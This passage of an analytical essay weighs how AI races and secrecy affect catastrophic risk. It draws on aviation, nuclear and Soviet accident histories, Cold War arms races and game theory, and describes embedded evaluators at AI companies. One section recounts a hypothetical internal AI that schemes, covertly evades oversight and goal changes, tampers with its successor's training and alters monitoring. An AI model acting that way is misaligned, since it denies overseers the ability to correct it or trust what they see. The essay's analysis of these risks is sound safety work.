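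Competition may still have done harm, since aircraft and air traffic control were improving and accident rates might have fallen faster without it. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially the smaller airlines. Financial trouble seems to have made some airlines less safe, even though flying did not become more dangerous overall under competition. AI developers that are losing money or falling behind may therefore be the ones to worry about.

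Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) that an airline's share price fell after a crash that was its fault, but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained part of the loss. Airlines also had reason to be careful because passengers could choose another airline, and pilots because they were on board the aircraft they flew.

But the 1978 law left safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration could still ground an aircraft or an airline, and independent investigators still published the causes of crashes so that every airline could learn from them. Airlines competed on price and service, but they all had to meet a minimum safety standard that the government enforced. In late 2026, the United States had no comparable licensing system for AI companies, and the White House accord left most of its enforcement to the companies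 themselves. The airline record is therefore better evidence about competition under firm safety rules than about competition without them.

Aviation also had many separate accidents to learn from, each with limited damage, and insurers could estimate the risk from past crashes. Nobody can estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this way, because none has happened, and the first might leave no survivors to learn from it.

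### People playing at races

In an experiment, researchers can see every choice competitors make. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people took more risks when they were behind. It analysed 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

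Players who won or tied could also suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. Its probability was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time would face a 45% chance of a setback.

The data supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had planned to test. People did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from a later exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, so they need confirmation.

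In that analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by 80% to 90%. Whether a player was ahead or behind had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, a lead was instead estimated to make another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

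Every participant had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful. That would have required a comparison group that played alone for the same rewards. The results do suggest that one competitor's carelessness makes others less careful, which fits OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. They also suggest that a developer who visibly slows down might get others to slow down. Anthropic at first declined to join OpenAI's pause, though it later suspended some training after accidents of its own.

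### A project with no customers or courts

A secret state project would lack much of what rewards caution in a company, and the pressures that seem to have helped persuade OpenAI to pause would be weak or absent. It would have no customers or share price to protect. People it harmed could not sue if they did not know it existed, and those who found out might be blocked by the government's legal immunity and its right to keep secrets out of court. Its researchers could resign, but they could not easily take their work to a competitor or explain publicly why they had left.

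A state project would also avoid some pressures to hurry. OpenAI's testers had less time in 2025 because the company wanted to release its models, but a project that never releases anything has no launch date to meet. It also needs no new investors, so it could delay for six months without going bankrupt. Whether it would delay depends on how its leaders see their foreign rival.

Public bodies can be careful even without pressure from customers. The American navy reports that it has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its crews live beside the reactors, foreign ports could refuse its ships after a serious leak, and its engineers have long experience running similar reactors. The staff of an AGI project would also have their own safety at stake, since a catastrophe would kill them too. But nobody would have operated such a system before, and fear for their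 own lives would not slow the staff down unless they already believed the system was dangerous.

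## Does secrecy make a catastrophic mistake more likely?

Secrecy probably makes a catastrophic mistake more likely, because fewer people can notice it in time. But some secret programmes have caught their own worst errors and some open ones haven't, and a developer needs some secrecy to prevent a dangerous model from being stolen.

### Few reviewers and fewer decision-makers

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the fullest case against secrecy in the 2025 AI Futures Project essay. His argument runs as follows.

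1. The project tells only a few teams, its leaders and its security staff what its newest systems can do.
2. A few dozen of these people judge whether the systems are aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials decides what to do.
3. The officials hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak.
4. The people in charge want to believe that they haven't taken a huge risk, and nobody independent is there to challenge them.
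5. They conclude that a misaligned system is aligned, and trust it with more access and responsibility.

Kokotajlo thinks this is the most likely outcome of a secret project. The decisions he has in mind would be hard for anyone. In one of his examples, researchers could retrain a system so that people could follow its reasoning, but retraining would take time and money, would make the system less powerful and might not work. Managers in a hurry could tell themselves that the system probably isn't thinking anything dangerous. The president could overrule them, but would not know enough about AI to see that they were wrong.

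Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to these questions. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault, 30 reviewers would have a 26% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99³⁰), and 300 would have a 95% chance.

Real reviewers are not independent. If they all rely on the same tests, and the system can fool those tests, 300 people will miss the fault just as 30 would. Outsiders therefore help most when they use different methods and have nothing to gain from a good result. They also have to persuade the people in charge, who may read a warning and go ahead anyway.

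The argument depends heavily on insiders deceiving themselves. A project could reduce that danger without telling the public anything if it employed determined critics, let them halt the work and protected them from its managers. Kokotajlo gives no evidence about how often secret projects manage this.

### A fault that one system passes to the next

A missed fault may also get worse while a system stays inside the company that built it. The main worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, is scheming. A system is scheming if it covertly pursues unintended goals while appearing to share its developers' goals.

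In their example, a company tells a system to improve its AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more compute and let it manage more of the work. Ethics and legal reviews then slow it down, and some of the staff try to change its goal. It covertly gets around both. Its results are good, so its training rewards the evasion along with the research, and it becomes more inclined to evade oversight. Because it helps to build its successor, it can tamter with that system's training, sabotage the safety research that might have exposed the fault, or alter the monitoring. The next system may then have the same fault and fewer people able to find it.

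Customers and independent researchers can notice strange behaviour in a released product, but not in a system that a company uses only internally. Developers can also improve AI through better methods, without building new data centres that outsiders might notice. Stix and colleagues therefore warn that an intelligence explosion inside a company might give outsiders no warning.

Stix and colleagues also calculate how fast this could go. Developers have recently needed about a third as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same performance. If AI raised that improvement from threefold to ninefold a year, a year's progress would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. That would double the rate of progress, not triple it as Stix and colleagues say. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also close to a doubling, although it measures test scores rather than training efficiency. If progress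 doubled in speed and each new system were as big an improvement as the last, reviewers would have half as long to examine each system before its replacement arrived.

The example is hypothetical. When Stix and colleagues wrote, researchers had caught models scheming in controlled tests, but the models weren't very competent at it. There was also no public evidence of how carefully companies checked systems for internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to later work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. A model could pass on that kind of fault, but the finding doesn't show that any model has done so.

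Tests just before release come too late for such problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar argument in January 2025. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because cars mostly endanger people after they are sold, but a powerful model can do harm during training. A project that never releases anything has even less reason to arrange outside tests, unless someone requires them during development.

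### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists working in secret on the Manhattan Project correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not cause human extinction by igniting the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss building a bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released could heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon found flaws in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the atmosphere could not burn this way.

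The fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Very hot electrons radiate energy away as they pass close to nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. A year after the first test, they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

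Internal review worked here. A member of the group raised the worry, the leader listened, and a colleague who had no reason to want a particular answer checked it. The physics was also well understood. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation", since nobody can yet calculate what goals a system will learn from its training.

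A handful of people nevertheless accepted the risk on behalf of everyone else, and it is unclear how much risk they would have tolerated. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that the physicists would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had used such a figure.

In 1954 American bomb designers tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that most of the lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this calculation with the earlier one. Similarly small groups of excellent physicists made both in secret, but only the earlier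 one was right. Outside physicists might have made the same assumption about lithium, so the error isn't clear evidence against secrecy.

A near miss at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is better evidence. Workers there enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project, but the army had not told them that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Officers did not want them to learn how much uranium a bomb needed. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw that the workers were storing the uranium dangerously. In the talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman recalled telling the officers, on Oppenheimer's advice, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers knew the danger, and the army agreed to let them be told.

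Removing the danger at Oak Ridge didn't require informing the public, because the people who lacked the information already worked for the project. An AGI project that kept its teams apart to prevent leaks could create the same danger. For example, the people testing a model might not know what another team had trained it to do.

### Two Soviet disasters

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The plant was secretly making biological weapons, in violation of a treaty the Soviet Union had joined. The best-known explanation comes from *Biohazard* (1999) by Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the weapons programme. Alibek wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without one. He was not there and heard the story from others.

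At least 66 people died, and Alibek believed the real number was over 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB seized hospital records, but two pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

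The earlier disaster happened on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The cooling system of a tank of liquid radioactive waste had failed, and the staff didn't repair it. The waste heated up and dried out, and the salts left behind exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. Fallout contaminated thousands of square kilometres. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area, many of them months later, without telling them why.

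Nobody is known to have died in the explosion itself. An often-quoted figure is 200 cancer deaths, though its origin is unclear, and some claims run into the thousands. These deaths are hard to separate from others because Mayak had also dumped radioactive waste into a nearby river for years.

The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. The CIA had known the outline for years without telling the public. So a rival government that discovers an accident by spying may not warn anyone else.

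### Did secrecy cause these accidents?

People at an open facility could also have made the immediate mistakes, forgetting to record that a filter was missing or neglecting a cooling system. Soviet managers at Mayak were also rushing to make plutonium, so competition with the United States may have mattered as much as secrecy.

Secrecy probably contributed more to the deaths at Sverdlovsk than to the accident at Mayak, because the Sverdlovsk plant could hardly have operated except in secret. If foreign inspectors had been able to visit, the Soviet Union would have had to close the plant or openly break the treaty. At Mayak, independent inspectors might have demanded better instruments and repairs, but they might not have noticed the tank.

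Concealment certainly made the consequences worse. Doctors in Sverdlovsk didn't know that their patients had inhaled spores, and some people near Mayak kept living on contaminated land. But after an existential catastrophe, good medical advice for survivors would no longer matter. For premise 4, the important question is whether hiding a small accident leads to a bigger one.

Chernobyl is a better example of that. In 1975 a reactor of the same design near Leningrad had a serious accident, and tests at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power. *INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the operators at Chernobyl had not been properly warned. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986, the rods probably helped cause the power surge that destroyed the reactor.

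Open programmes fail too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at a university in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox. The virus almost certainly came from a laboratory on the floor below, whose researchers had published their work openly. But doctors soon identified the disease, the government held an inquiry and published its report, and laboratories around the world gave up their stocks of the virus until only two still had any. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on live television, after engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. Seven astronauts died. The public could watch the launch but didn't know about the warning.

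An AI company could publish everything its models can do but keep quiet about a dispute among its staff over whether the models are safe. When companies do describe their failures, others can learn from them, as they could from the break-ins of 2026. A secret project could use those accounts to fix similar faults of its own, but nobody outside the project could learn from its accidents.

### What secrecy protects

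Outsiders sometimes have good reason to want a project to keep secrets. Thieves can steal a powerful model once it is trained, even if nobody is using it. They could then remove its safeguards and use it to design weapons or break into computers. METR, which argues for more openness, accepts that transparency can conflict with security and that hiding a model's existence gives it some protection. A detailed report on how a company sped up its research would also help rivals speed up theirs.

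Nick Bostrom examined these conflicts in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about safety methods and goals, which he thought mostly good, from openness about science, code and abilities. Publishing science and code spreads the benefits of AI, makes them harder for one group to monopolise, and gives outsiders better tools for safety work. But it also helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time to stop and fix a problem, so Bostrom worried that it could make a race more dangerous. Openness about abilities could do the same if it showed developers that they were nearly level. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge often makes teams cut precautions.

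Kokotajlo used to have the same worry, but dropped it mainly because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He had also assumed power would be safe with well-meaning people, but now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo no longer thinks the only options are to hide a model or give it away. Under his compromise, a company would tell the public what its newest systems can do and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems are not endangering people, and let its employees criticise that argument in public. It would not give the models' files to anyone outside the company. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and says he is not confident about any of this.

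His claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can is doubtful. OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, so it evidently had some choice about its speed, and news of a rival's breakthrough might have made it less willing to slow down. Giving 10,000 people access is also risky, because if even one in a thousand wanted to misuse the model, the monitoring would have to stop all ten of them. Publishing the safety case is easier to defend, since a company can usually explain why it trusts a system without teaching anyone how to build it. Bostrom and Kokotajlo both favour that kind of openness.

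### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 the leading companies began trying a more cautious approach, in which a few outsiders see confidential work and publish part of what they find. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

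Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic had held a veto over the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

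Anthropic can still require redactions. METR's study of research speed listed the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where they had to take METR's word. METR took no payment for the study, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

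| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well the monitoring works | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays |
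| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

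Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks' access to a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They cannot publish any results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters most for a hidden project. If they found that such a model was deceiving its developers, the public would not hear about it from them. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get their complete findings.

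None of these evaluators can order a company to stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff, and that some of them share a building and have close social ties with people at AI companies.

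The criticism of METR's authority is correct. METR later published strong criticism of Anthropic's safety evidence, which is evidence of its independence but does not prove that it would be as blunt if its access were at stake. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore them when making decisions.

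In November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, tested the limits of this confidential arrangement by asking Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Legislators already handle military secrets in confidence, so Anthropic would have to explain why its secrets can't be handled the same way.

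### Could a classified project accept the same?

Reviewers can catch mistakes in work that stays secret. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's classified work, and because they compete, each has a reason to find faults in the other's. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is independent of the Department of Energy and examines the safety of the department's weapons plants. The board can see classified information and issue public recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject but must answer publicly.

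A classified AGI project could have similar evaluators. They would need security clearances, access to the models during training, and somebody outside the agency to report to, such as the intelligence committees of Congress. They could tell those committees what the project had refused to show them, as METR tells the public. The added risk of leaks would be small, because adding six evaluators to a 300-person project would increase the number of people with access by only 2%.

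The government would still control the evaluators' clearances, so it could remove a troublesome evaluator, much as Anthropic could end METR's access. An evaluator who resigned could not explain why in public. There may also be few people who understand the newest AI systems, can get a clearance and have no stake in the project. If the evaluators all came from the agency that ran the project, they might share the assumptions they were supposed to check.

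A publicly acknowledged project could publish its evaluators' general conclusions without the technical evidence. A project whose existence was secret could not publish even those conclusions, because doing so would reveal that it existed. It could accept reviewers with security clearances, but its leaders might not want them if, like Groves, they feared interference from Congress. Congress could require in advance that any such project be independently reviewed, but the few legislators who knew about a particular project would have to make sure that the review happened.

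## Could a government's fear of losing make the danger worse?

It could, because a government that thinks it is losing may rush its own AI project or try to sabotage its rival's. More than once in the twentieth century, governments raced to catch up with rivals who were not ahead. Some of their fears were justified, though, and governments usually learned too late which ones were.

### Assuming the worst

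In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, political scientist Sarah Kreps describes how this fear grows through what political scientists call the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms too, which the first country takes as proof that it was right to worry. Spies can photograph and count missiles, but progress in AI lies mostly in code, data and private computing clusters, which are much harder for a rival to assess.

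A frightened government can speed up its own project or try to stop its rival's. If it speeds up when it is actually ahead, it takes unnecessary risks, like the leader that misjudges its lead in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It can try to stop a rival by restricting chip exports, by sabotage or, at worst, by war. Secrecy makes both responses more likely if the government hears of its rival's project, because a rumour doesn't show whether the project is a small study or nearly finished.

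Kreps concludes from this that a faster race could be safer than a slow one, because she thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. However, she assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of one another's training runs, which a secret project hides. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners.

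### The race against a German bomb

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) describes two cases in which well-meaning American experts helped start a race against an opponent who was not racing. The first was the race for the atomic bomb. German chemists were the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would have a bomb before anyone else. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped write. Roosevelt approved a full atomic programme on 9 October 1941.

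In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the chief scientist, could not promise that a bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, a possibility that Oppenheimer's group was also studying in Berkeley that summer.

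The Americans knew none of this when they built their factories. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but General Groves would not rely on that conclusion. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies found proof in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that the Germans had not even built a working reactor. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test.

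The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when it became clear that there was no German bomb to fear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 for that reason, but almost none of his colleagues followed. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned unsuccessfully to restrict the bomb's use against Japan. By then the bomb was meant for Japan instead of Germany, and the project had a large staff and $2 billion of public spending to justify.

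Belfield thinks the scientists' fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though that is a guess. Their decision was reasonable given the information they had in 1941, and if Germany had tried to build a bomb and succeeded, nobody would call the Manhattan Project a mistake. It is harder to defend how little anyone reconsidered after Strasbourg.

### Missiles the Soviet Union had not built

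The second case began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. It launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October, and on 7 November a committee of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the air force. He read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

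Photographs from the first spy satellites ended the scare in 1961. The declassified estimate from that September put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, remembered the number as four missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 not to build its first missile in large numbers. Analysts had been using the supposed build-up as evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world, so Ellsberg had to reconsider that belief too.

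Several people knew, or could have known, that the missile gap was not real. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, knew he was lying when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Eisenhower doubted the gap because American spy planes had found so few missiles, but he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights. Army and navy intelligence staffs expected far fewer Soviet missiles than the air force did, and the air force stood to get most of the American ones. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield estimates that the scare brought the build-up forward by about five years.

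Correcting the mistake was also risky. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and helped to cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Belfield treats the test as a reply to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible, because putting shorter-range missiles there was a quick way for the Soviet Union to make up for having so few long-range ones.

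Something similar had happened earlier with bombers. From 1954 to 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had about 30 of the bomber that had caused the most alarm, and it built only 93 in total.

These cases show that very able people with access to secret information can be wrong for years, and that a weapons programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone. They don't show how often such fears are mistaken, because Belfield looked specifically for mistaken races.

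### RYaN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s the Soviet government feared a surprise nuclear attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for one. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for signs of it, called RYaN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told its officers in London to watch for lights burning late at the Ministry of Defence and for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are unpaid.

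Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later explained that many officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports made Moscow more worried, and it asked for more.

The KGB also had a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. According to an American review from 1990, declassified in 2015, the Soviet leaders thought they would be safe at 60% and in serious danger at 40%. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. A government that tracked an AI race with a single number could frighten itself in the same way, particularly if its rival hid the results the number depended on.

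From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its headquarters practised the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. It came at a bad time, two months after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner and shortly before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, apparently with nuclear weapons on board. Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. A 1990 review called this advice lucky and ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviet Union might be.

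Historians disagree about how close war came. The review concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who helped to get it declassified, also considers the danger real in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on Soviet-bloc archives. He found that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the exercise was only an exercise, and he found no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. American intelligence had reached a similar view in 1984. Miles has the better evidence about that week. But RYaN is well documented, and through it the Soviet Union spent years looking for an attack that nobody was planning.

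Spying also reduced the danger. Gordievsky's reports persuaded British and American leaders that some of the Soviet fear was genuine, and in January 1984 President Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech.

### Why a race could bring an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If China and Russia believe this too, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They would then have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

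A rival would not lightly start a nuclear war over a data centre, but it might think it could hack the project's computers or bomb a few buildings without provoking an all-out response. It might also think this was less dangerous than letting the project succeed. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which lagging countries regularly attacked. As with the role-playing exercise in Paris, the result depends partly on the rules.

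They see three ways for a country to race without much risk of war, and doubt all of them.

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But in that case they aren't racing, and the main reason to race is gone.
- It might hide how close it is, which they think unlikely.
- Its rivals might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But this requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

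Better security does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the project's work, it loses its lead. If they can't, rivals may decide that only an attack will stop the project. Moving all the work to one guarded site makes theft harder, but it also makes the project easier to bomb.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that leaders' beliefs matter more here than the real state of the technology, but doubts that war is likely, because major wars are rare and leaders tend to avoid gambles they know are large. China might also prefer to let the United States build AGI first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use, so attacking would make no sense. Mueller worries more about small covert attacks, which are cheap and hard to trace and could escalate. He advises the country leading a race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, though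 companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that two countries in an AI race face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Supporters of racing often assume that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one country's payoffs in each game. The trust-dilemma numbers are Katzke and Futerman's, except that their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0 by mistake. The 12 is an illustration.

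| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In both games, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because 1 is better than 0. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should also hold back in the trust dilemma, since 10 is better than 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, since 12 is better than 10.

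The trust dilemma can still end in a race if each country is too suspicious of the other. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if 10*p* > 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, a government could think its rival would probably cheat and still be right to hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections don't have to be perfect.

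That conclusion depends on racing being almost as bad as losing. If racing alone were worth 9 and a race between both countries were worth 5, the government would have to be at least 83% sure that its rival would not race. People disagree about these two payoffs. Katzke and Futerman set them low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. A president who expects the United States to win safely would set them much higher, and might see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

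One of their examples shows how much the decision to build can depend on a guess about the rival. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore go ahead, to halve the risk. But if the real chance of China building one was only 5%, going ahead doubles the risk.

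Inspectors could correct that kind of error, but governments dislike letting them in. An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise without revealing secrets that would help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence, because the largest data centres are easy to see and are distinct from most civilian AI. They accept that it would be harder if developers could train such a system on far fewer chips, or on chips spread over many sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic because military and civilian AI are often identical and run throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies first agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware.

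### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers want to use the fear of attack to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, the others sabotage its project. Because every country expects this, none makes the attempt.

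The saboteurs would start by spying on the project, then covertly damage its training runs, then openly hack the power stations or cooling systems that its data centres depend on. They would bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think that countries can already do most of this, so the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. To reduce the risk of war, they want governments to say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

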